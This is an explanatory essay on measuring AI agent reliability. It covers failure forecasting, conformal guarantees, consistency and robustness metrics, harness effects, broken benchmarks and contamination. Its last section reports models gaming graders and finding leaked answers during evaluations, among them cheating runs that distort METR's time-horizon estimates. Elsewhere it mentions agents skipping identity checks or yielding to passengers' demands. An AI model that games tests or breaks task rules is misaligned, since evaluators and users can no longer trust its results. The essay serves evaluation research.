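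A model's own reliability matters much less when a machine can check its answer. Formal mathematics is the clearest case. A proof assistant such as Lean uses a small program to check that each step of a proof follows from the rules of its logic. Even if a model failed 999 times in 1,000, the one proof that passed would be as good as a mathematician's, provided that the checking program is sound and the formal statement means what people think it means. Beisbart mentions OpenAI's claim in 2026 that a system of 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, and reports that disputes about it remain. A machine-checked proof can at least narrow such a dispute to whether the formal statement is the right one.

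Few everyday tasks come with such a checker. Part of the refund task does, because ordinary code can recalculate the amount from the fare rules once the agent has identified the ticket and the reason for the claim. There is no similar checker for whether the passenger's letter counts as a medical reason. Even where a checker exists, it only prevents wrong answers from being accepted and does not ensure that the agent will find a right one in the time the passenger is willing to wait.

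### Extrapolating to rare failures

A test of 1,000 prompts usually records only whether each prompt produced a failure. But a model's output is partly random, so each prompt has some probability of producing a bad answer, even if a single try goes well. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. They measured it for each test prompt and studied how the largest value grows with the number of prompts.

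They found that the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts roughly follows a power law in the number of prompts. Testers could use this pattern to predict failures before seeing any, as an invented example shows. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4, so the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10^−2, and the worst of 100,000 will produce a bad answer one time in ten.

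The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes maxima, and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores after transforming them. Jones and colleagues tried it on two Claude models from 2024 and the base models behind them, using prompts that asked for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts missed so badly that the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

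The central assumption is that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. The attackers in these experiments also did not adapt to the model's replies. The method further assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data, but a failure that needs a particular trigger, absent from every test prompt, would not show up in the ten highest scores. In most of the experiments, the team calculated the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword directly from the model, which requires access that outside testers often lack.

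*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) later supported the approach under the same assumption. It used 7,725 queries (309 questions, each in 25 paraphrases), estimated the risk of 30% of them, and reliably predicted the worst case among the rest. Scale matters because, if 99.9% of queries have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 63% for 1,000 queries and nearly 100% for 10,000.

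Failures in everyday use are easier to project, since the expected number is the volume of queries multiplied by the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this calculation from 9,000 outputs per model on 90 prompts, using three definitions of failure. The first counts only harmful answers, the second adds any answer to a prompt that the model should have refused, and the third also adds gibberish. A forecast of incidents per million queries means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

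### Conformal guarantees

The last reply is to accept that the model will make mistakes and try to guarantee a limit on how often it makes them. Conformal prediction does this without a theory of how the model works. The airline takes, say, 99 past requests for which it knows the right decision. It gives each request a score that is high when the model gave little weight to that decision, and uses the 95th smallest score as a cut-off. For a new request, the agent lists every decision whose score is at or below the cut-off. The list will contain the right decision with a probability of at least 95%.

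This works because, if the new request comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the score of its right decision is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of landing in the first 95. Ties only raise that chance. This holds for any model, but a bad one produces longer lists. The airline can send every request whose list has more than one decision to a clerk.

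The guarantee assumes that old and new requests are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A storm or a new fare rule breaks that assumption. As with test results, reweighting the old scores can compensate for a known change in the mixture of requests but not for a new kind of request. The guarantee is also an average over all requests. If 90% of passengers write in English and the lists contain the right decision for 98% of them, coverage could be 95% overall but only 68% for everyone else.

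A cruder but common method lets the agent act alone whenever its confidence exceeds a cut-off that worked on a sample. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested how well this keeps errors within a promised limit, which could be exceeded in at most 5% of repeated draws. A rule that allowed no margin for chance failed this standard in 147 of 190 cases, and in those cases it exceeded the limit in 29% to 48% of draws on average. A rule with a statistical margin reduced this to between 1.5% and 2.7%, but left 51 to 165 more decisions per 1,000 to people. Where a formal guarantee is needed, the paper recommends Learn then Test, which treats each possible cut-off as a hypothesis and accepts only those that pass a statistical test. Such a guarantee still needs fresh, correctly labelled cases that resemble future ones, so an airline that relies on it has to keep paying clerks to decide some refunds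 by hand.

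## Controlled tests of consistency and changed conditions

A simulated help desk is an inexpensive way to look for an agent's weaknesses. Researchers can give the agent the same request several times to see whether it acts consistently, then reword the request or make a tool fail and see what changes. A few hundred runs cannot show that an agent fails only once in a million runs, but current agents fail often enough for a few hundred to reveal a pattern.

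Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran such tests on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Princeton University team surveyed how industries such as aviation and nuclear power approach reliability and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Its twelve metrics measure these. Safety here means only that the agent keeps to the rules and that any violations do limited harm.

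The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA's 165 questions require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps, and the grader accepts only the known answer. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated passenger and succeeds only if it leaves the booking database in the right state. Nearly half of the 50 airline tasks contained errors, so the team used the 26 that other researchers had verified.

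According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero where they could. Runs can still differ at that setting, because servers handle requests in varying batches and the order of the arithmetic affects the rounding. Users cannot choose a temperature for the reasoning models, so those ran on their default settings.

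### Scoring consistency

To score outcome consistency, the researchers work out an agent's success rate p on each task, calculate

C = (2p − 1)²

and average C over all tasks. A task the agent always completes scores 1, one it completes half the time scores 0, and one it completes 80% of the time scores 0.36. A task it always fails also scores 1, because the formula only measures whether the runs agree. Agent A, which fails on the same ten refunds in every test, would therefore score 1.0, while agent B, which fails on a random tenth, would score 0.64.

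An earlier version of the paper got this calculation wrong. It used a formula meant for estimating a population's variance from a small sample, which made the score negative for every task with mixed results, and the software rounded negative scores up to 0. Four successes in five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36. The old average score was in effect the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. In *New Paper*, a blog post on that version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30% to 75%. The study's online dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, uses the corrected formula and includes several newer models. It shows averages between 0.55 and 0.87 over the two benchmarks.

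The corrected score measures consistency in the runs that took place, and it slightly overestimates consistency in future runs. Five runs will sometimes agree by luck, so agent B's measured score would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64. With only three runs, it would average 0.76. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

Two further metrics measure how similar an agent's actions are across runs. One compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, and the other counts the edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. Suppose the refund agent looks up the booking, reads the fare rules and pays, but in the next run reads the rules first. Both runs contain the same actions, so they score 1 on the first metric. Two of the three steps are in different places, so they score 0.33 on the second. A last metric measures how much the cost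 and duration of a task vary between runs.

### All five times

An airline that handles the same kind of request every day usually cares more about repeated success than about agreement, so pass^k is the more useful number for it. Agent B, whose attempts succeed independently nine times in ten, has a 59% chance of succeeding on all five attempts (pass^5) and a 99.999% chance of succeeding on at least one (pass@5). A developer who reruns a failed task until it works experiences something close to pass@5, while a passenger whose refund the agent pays only once cares about the single attempt.

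Agent A has the same average success rate but a pass^5 of 90%. Any other mixture of easy and hard tasks with that average gives a pass^5 between those of the two agents, so an agent's pass^5 can only be measured by repeated runs.

Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports such repeated runs for 18 models on routine office tasks. GPT-5.5, at maximum reasoning effort, came first with a pass^5 of 52%. Several other GPT and Claude models scored in the high 40s, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model with public weights, scored 33%. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.5's average success rate on a single attempt must lie between 52% and 88%. Toloka designed the benchmark itself and sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

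*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines pass^k with changes to the tasks and deliberate tool failures. A tester can separately raise the number of attempts, the strength of the changes and the rate of tool failures, then plot success rates as a surface instead of reporting one number. The approach borrows from chaos engineering, in which companies deliberately break parts of their own systems to see how well the rest keeps working.

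Repeated runs also allow a different question, which is how much of an agent's error comes from inconsistency. On a task with success rate p, the average error is 1 − p, and it splits into two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (1 − p)² is the squared bias, the part that would remain if the agent always gave its average result. The term p(1 − p) is the variance between runs. Agent A's error is all bias, because it fails on the same cases every time. For agent B, with p = 0.9 on every case, 90% of the error is variance. Anthropic's *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses this kind of split to study how frontier models fail, and finds that variance's share of the error grows the longer a model reasons and acts. For an airline, this would make long, complicated claims harder to handle with a fixed rule about which cases go to a clerk.

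### Accuracy has risen faster than consistency

Princeton University publishes separate scores for each model on each benchmark. The figures below for three models come from its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and from the GAIA results in its *Benchmark*. Every score except accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

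| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Robustness to rewording | Robustness to tool faults | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.2, GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
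| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. It excludes safety because averaging would hide a rare catastrophe.

They conclude that 24 months of model releases brought only small improvements in reliability, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The improvement looks small partly because of how reliability is scored. Averaged over both benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku completes 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.69 for reliability, while the agent at the top of the dashboard completes 74.6% and scores 0.87. Haiku's reliability score is high because the formula counts consistent failure as reliable, which leaves less room for later models to improve. Measured by the distance to a perfect score, the top agent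 closes about 70% of Haiku's gap in accuracy and about 58% of its gap in reliability, so reliability still lags, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

The consistency scores are stronger evidence. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled, while outcome consistency rose from 0.58 to 0.60. With five runs, a question with mixed results scores at least 0.04, so an average of 0.60 means GPT-5.5 gave mixed results on at least 41% of the questions. Overall reliability on GAIA rose from 0.72 to 0.79, almost entirely because of improved robustness, and mostly because of better handling of tool faults. This may be why Princeton University describes GPT-5.5 as no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor, although the overall score is higher.

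The τ-bench scores should carry less weight because they come from only 26 tasks. The paper describes five runs of each task, but the scores fit three runs better. For instance, 79.5% is 62 successes out of 78 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 130 runs gives that figure. If each task ran three times, Claude 3 Haiku gave mixed results on seven tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and GPT-5.5 on five. A difference of one or two tasks could easily be chance.

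Agents are better at choosing the same actions than at putting them in the same order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 for using a similar mix of actions from run to run and 0.53 for using a similar sequence. Its resource use also varies, with a score of 0.61, which implies that the standard deviation of quantities such as cost and time is typically about half the average. An airline could budget for that variation, but an auditor would not be able to identify a normal procedure that the agent follows when deciding refunds.

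Larger models tend to be better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but they are often no more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its runs can diverge more. They also warn that variation is not always a fault, since a brainstorming tool should give different answers each time and an agent that tries several routes may handle obstacles better.

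### Rewording the request

People have long changed details of a problem that should not matter to test whether a model understands it. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) replaced the names and numbers in school mathematics word problems and found that models did worse when only the numbers changed. Rabanser and colleagues applied the same idea to agents. They had GPT-4o rewrite every instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For τ-bench, they also told the simulated passenger to write this way throughout the conversation.

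The robustness score is the agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. On GAIA it ranges from 0.66 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00. The agent that ranks first on GAIA for overall reliability scores only 0.77, so its accuracy falls from 68.5% on the original questions to about 53% on the reworded ones. The most accurate agent falls from 79.2% to about 70%.

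On τ-bench, most frontier models lose little accuracy when a passenger words a request differently. The researchers attribute the difference from GAIA to the structure of the tasks. An airline agent has only a few tools, and a reworded refund request still leads it to the same ones. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question may lead the agent to run a different web search and base every later step on the results. If the researchers are right, robustness to wording depends on how much freedom the agent has, and a refund agent with access to the open web might be more sensitive to phrasing.

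The rewordings are themselves a source of error. The researchers' software removed formatting debris and very short outputs, but it would not catch a rewording that changes how hard the task is. In one of their own examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a rewording names both France and Paris, which the agent would otherwise have to identify. Other rewordings may have left out a detail that the agent needed. Reading a sample of the rewordings could show roughly how often the difficulty changed, which would make the size of the drop on GAIA easier to interpret.

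### Failing tools and reformatted data

Technical faults seem to have little effect on most of the same agents. The researchers made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, using timeouts, server errors, refused connections and, occasionally, garbled or empty replies. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy, while GPT-5.2 kept 62%.

The test may have been gentler than the 20% suggests. In the pseudocode that the researchers published, the program that creates a fault also retries the call up to three times before it returns an error to the agent. These retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the chance that all three fail is

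0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105

and an agent would see an error on only 0.2 × 0.105, or about 2%, of its calls. In a task with 20 tool calls, that gives a 35% chance of meeting any error at all. If every fault reached the agent, the chance would be about 99%. The high scores therefore show that agents cope well with occasional errors, which they can often fix by calling the tool again. They say little about an airline whose payment system is down for an hour.

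To test how agents handle reformatted data, the researchers renamed fields, changed a departure time from 14:00 to 2:00 PM, or wrapped the airline's reply in an extra layer. Scores were again high, with no agent below 0.91 on GAIA. These changes affect only how the data look, and leave the fare rules in the refund example the same. The researchers acknowledge that these tests cover a small part of the changes agents meet in real use.

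### Confidence and rule-breaking

After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. They then grouped the answers by confidence and calculated a calibration score, which is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success. Calibration has improved a great deal. On τ-bench, for example, Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.33 (an average gap of 67 percentage points) and GPT-5.5 scored 0.89 (11 points). Claude models stand out on this measure, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that consistently underestimated its success on GAIA.

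An agent can be well calibrated and still not help a clerk decide which refunds to check. If it succeeds on 70% of cases and reports 70% confidence in every one, it is perfectly calibrated. The researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen task it completed than about a randomly chosen task it failed. A score of 0.5 means that its confidence is no better than chance at separating successes from failures. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scores 0.72 and GPT-5.2 scores 0.57. On GAIA, the most accurate agent scores only 0.57, while Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate, scores 0.73.

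The headline predictability score can hide this weakness. It is the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A clerk who ignored GPT-5.5's stated confidence and wrote down its average success rate on τ-bench, 79.5%, for every case would get

1 − 0.795 × 0.205 = 0.837

GPT-5.5 has a predictability score of 0.844. GPT-5.2 scores 0.695, lower than the 0.761 it would get by always giving its average accuracy, 60.3%, as its confidence. The agents' confidence in individual cases therefore added almost nothing for GPT-5.5 and was misleading for GPT-5.2. An agent's predictability score also rises as its accuracy moves above 50%, even if it gets no better at recognizing its own mistakes.

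The researchers also tested whether agents could raise their accuracy by declining the tasks they were least confident about. On τ-bench, most did no better than if they had declined tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models did somewhat better than chance. For the airline, this ability matters more than calibration, because sending uncertain refunds to a clerk only works if the agent is uncertain about the ones it would get wrong.

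To assess safety, GPT-4o read each agent's full record and judged whether it had broken any of a list of rules. On τ-bench, violations included refunding the wrong amount, skipping the identity check and giving in to a passenger who demanded an exception. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across the models. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones. Claude 3 Haiku kept to the rules in 36% of its runs, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for GPT-5.2.

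The combined safety score multiplies the share of runs with a violation by the average severity of those violations and subtracts the result from 1. For GPT-5.5 the share is 0.064 and the severity 0.6, which gives a score of 0.96. Despite this high score, an airline handling 1,000 requests a day would have 64 runs a day that break a rule at that violation rate. GPT-4o judged both the violations and their severity, and Rabanser and colleagues list the use of a language model as judge among the study's weaknesses.

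### The harness changes the score

Every figure above comes from a model running in a particular harness, and Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured how much the harness matters. He fixed his hypotheses and methods in advance and ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5, on the two easier levels of GAIA, with three attempts per question. Each model ran in three harnesses. The first had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, the second had it write a plan and then carry it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The choice of harness alone changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points, nearly the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on GAIA in the Princeton tests.

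In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% in a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models. The higher score is better evidence of what a customer could get from Astra with OpenAI's own tools.

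The Princeton team has seen the same effect in its own work. Its leaderboard for agents, *HAL*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the CORE-Bench benchmark with Anthropic's Claude Code as its harness than with the leaderboard's own, especially after the team corrected some grading errors by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved. While auditing the harness for the reliability study, the researchers also found that their agent had failed every GAIA task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. They also closed several ways for the agent to reach the answers to GAIA questions.

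Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark and say that another could produce a quite different reliability profile. A faulty harness can make a model look consistent for the wrong reason, as with the Excel files, where the agent would fail every time and so score 1 for consistency. A company can improve its agent by changing the harness, without waiting for a new model, but a published reliability score is of little use if the company runs the model in a different harness.

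### Longer tasks

Most of these tasks take minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how success changes with task length, defined as the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

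The gap between the two horizons depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by a constant factor each time the length doubles:

odds = (h / t)^b

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness. The odds of success are 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 at the 80% horizon. If the odds halve with every doubling of length, then b = 1 and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 16-hour 50% horizon would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks. If the odds fall by only a third with each doubling, that model's 80% horizon is about an hour and a half.

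The horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. Even with b = 1, succeeding on 99% of tasks requires odds of 99, which the 16-hour model would reach only on tasks of about ten minutes. This figure is an extrapolation of the curve, and tests that include few very short tasks can't confirm it. Still, it explains why people can be impressed when a model finishes a two-day project and disappointed when the same model gets a simple request wrong.

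The 80% horizon is also an average over tasks, so a model could reach it by always completing 80% of the tasks of a given length and never completing the rest. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency rose with difficulty for some models and fell for others. They think some agents became more consistent on hard tasks because they failed every time. Most models' spending was less predictable on hard tasks, and Gemini and many Claude models took many more actions on them.

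### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues accept that these problems would disappear in a model with perfect accuracy, which would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence in every answer. But they think current models are too far from perfect accuracy for this to matter in practice, and they expect that to continue because researchers design harder benchmarks as models improve. They argue that, at the same accuracy, developers can debug and constrain an agent like A much more easily than one like B.

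Measuring reliability separately is most valuable for agents of middling accuracy, and matters less as accuracy approaches 100% because reliability then has less room to vary. At an average success rate of 80%, pass^5 can be anywhere between 33% and 80%, but at 99% it must be between 95% and 99%. Outcome consistency cannot fall below (2a − 1)², where a is the average success rate, so its minimum is 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%.

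The dashboard also gives the sceptic some support. The six agents with the highest overall reliability all complete at least 66% of tasks, and the six with the lowest all complete less than 53%. Reliability and capability tend to rise together, even though consistency has risen slowly. The sceptic's argument fails on robustness, because even perfect accuracy on P, in the earlier notation, does not determine performance on Q.

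Rabanser and colleagues argue that the acceptable failure rate depends on who acts on the agent's output. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of cases may still be a useful assistant if a clerk approves each refund, but they consider the same rate unacceptable if the agent pays passengers directly. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into service, and rerun the tests regularly as the surrounding systems change.

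Such a threshold would rest on limited evidence. The study used a single harness and an automatic judge, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that other researchers could reasonably choose different metrics, and that it leaves out deliberate attacks. Running the agents at zero temperature may also have made them look more consistent than they would be in use, because some need a higher temperature to do their best work.

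Rabanser and colleagues also explain why their scores are not failure probabilities. Engineers define reliability as the chance that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Calculating it requires an agreed definition of failure, a known distribution of demands and a description of the conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are missing for agents, since agents may encounter any web page or request, and may reach a correct result by breaking a rule. An airline could use the scores to see which of two refund agents is more consistent on these 26 tasks, but not to estimate how often either one will overpay passengers.

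## Flawed benchmarks, cheating and models that notice tests

Errors in a test, like those in nearly half of τ-bench's original airline tasks, can push a score either way. A grader that rejects correct solutions makes a model look worse than it is, and a grader that accepts wrong ones makes it look better. Let s be the share of tasks the model really solves, r the chance that the grader rejects a correct solution, and w the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

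measured score = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)w

If a grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct solutions and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones, a model that solves 20% of the tasks scores 26%, while one that solves 90% scores 82%. The grader overstates the weak model's ability and understates the strong one's. Wrongly rejected solutions matter more as models improve, and even a perfect model can't score above 90% with this grader.

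### Wrong answer keys and broken graders

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model reads the description of a bug, changes the code, and passes if the new code satisfies tests that the model cannot see. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. When the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems were to blame. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six software engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a function name, so they rejected many fixes that worked. In 26, the tests checked for features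 that the description did not ask for. The other seven had assorted flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 struggled with. Faulty tests cause failures, so this sample will contain a much higher share of them than the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500. Few of the other 362 can have impossible tests, because o3 solved them consistently, but some may have tests so weak that they accept a bad fix. OpenAI's sample could not reveal those, because problems with weak tests look easy. The audit therefore mainly measures how far the benchmark understated models' ability. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible, a model could score at most 83.6%, not far above the record.

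OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but retracted that advice in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI ran an automated filter over the 731 public tasks, which flagged 286 as suspect. Software agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers also reviewed each suspect task, and their review marked 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole public set is broken, but this could be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

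Some of these flaws inflate the models' scores. The engineers judged that the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks was a test that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents put this share at 4.1%. By the lower count of broken tasks, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 72.6%, but the best model scored 80.3%. At least 7.7 points must therefore have come from broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses about hidden requirements or prior knowledge of the solution. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

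Mathematics benchmarks can contain many errors, even though problems with a single correct answer should be easier to grade. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI once estimated, from second reviews of a random sample, that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, a notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. The following month Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. According to Epoch posts relayed in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the rankings stayed broadly similar but scores rose across the board, so the errors had mostly counted against the models.

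The first estimate was probably so low because it relied on human reviewers, who can easily miss a mistake in a problem that takes hours or days to solve. OpenAI also thinks better models have made benchmark flaws easier to find. But if reviewers focus on problems where strong models disagree with the answer key, they'll tend to miss wrong keys that a model happens to match.

### Contamination

A model's training data may also include the test problems or their solutions, a problem researchers call contamination. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its problems come from public code that many developers use to train models, and people discuss the benchmark widely online. OpenAI compares the effect to showing students an exam in advance, since they will do better than students who never saw the questions, even if they don't remember the answers.

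One way to detect contamination is to get the model to recite the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each SWE-bench Verified problem for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much each reply revealed. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and Gemini did so in one case when given only the task's identification number. Reciting a solution is strong evidence that a model was trained on it, but failing to recite one is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because a model can learn something useful from a text without memorising it.

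Another sign of contamination is a model solving problems that should be nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems, which are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-problem benchmark. In one of them, its chain of thought mentioned a software feature that the tests required but the description left out. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. A faulty test can therefore reward contamination, because a model that remembers the fix passes while one that works from the description fails. A ranking of developers would then partly reflect whose training data contained more of the benchmark.

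The most convincing check is to use problems written after the model's training data ended. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, up from 69.3 for its predecessor, and that the exam took place after the model's training cutoff. However, the olympiad has only six problems, and it will be a clean test only for models trained before the solutions came out.

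Keeping problems private is safer, but somebody still has access to them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath questions and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch holds back. This access does not mean that OpenAI trained on them. The 50 hidden questions allow a check, because a model that did much better on the questions OpenAI could see would look suspicious.

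Contamination also weakens the limit testers can put on a model's failure rate. If the refund agent passed all 300 cases in a test but had memorised the answers to 100 of them, only the other 200 would count as evidence about new cases, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 1% to 1.5%.

### Cheating during the test

A model can cheat during a test even if it has never seen the test beforehand. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) searched its own records for such cases. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting "a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation", so that the result no longer measures what it should. It distinguishes solution contamination, where the model finds information that reveals the answer, from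 grader gaming, where the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

This definition applies whether or not the model meant to cheat or understood that it was breaking a rule. NIST explains that the evaluator's intent is what matters for measurement. If an airline's refund agent closes a claim by marking it "paid" without sending any money, the airline's test has failed to measure refunds, whatever the agent understood.

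Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of runs on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, a similar share on SWE-bench Verified, and at least 4.8% on an internal cybersecurity benchmark. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. For example, at a rate of 0.3%, a reviewer who reads the records of 100 randomly chosen runs has only a 26% chance of seeing at least one case.

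Other evaluators have measured larger effects. NIST cites Scale AI, which found that scores fell by about 15% when it blocked models' access to a website that hosts many benchmarks. NIST also cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common tasks, so that any success had to be cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

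In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
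| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

METR usually counts runs in which the model cheated as failures, which understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes overstates its ability, because the model did not do the work. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

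METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and which one comes closest depends on the claim it is meant to support. The 11.3-hour figure is better for estimating how long a job the model can finish, because faked work counts as failure. Assessing the most dangerous thing the model could do requires knowing what it could achieve without shortcuts, and the data do not settle that. METR judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but based this on the general trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

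Cheating doesn't always distort a score much. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 hard web searches, and obtained the answers. Anthropic found that a multi-agent version of the model had reached 11 answers by unintended routes, and reran those problems with the leaks blocked. The model still solved eight of them, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

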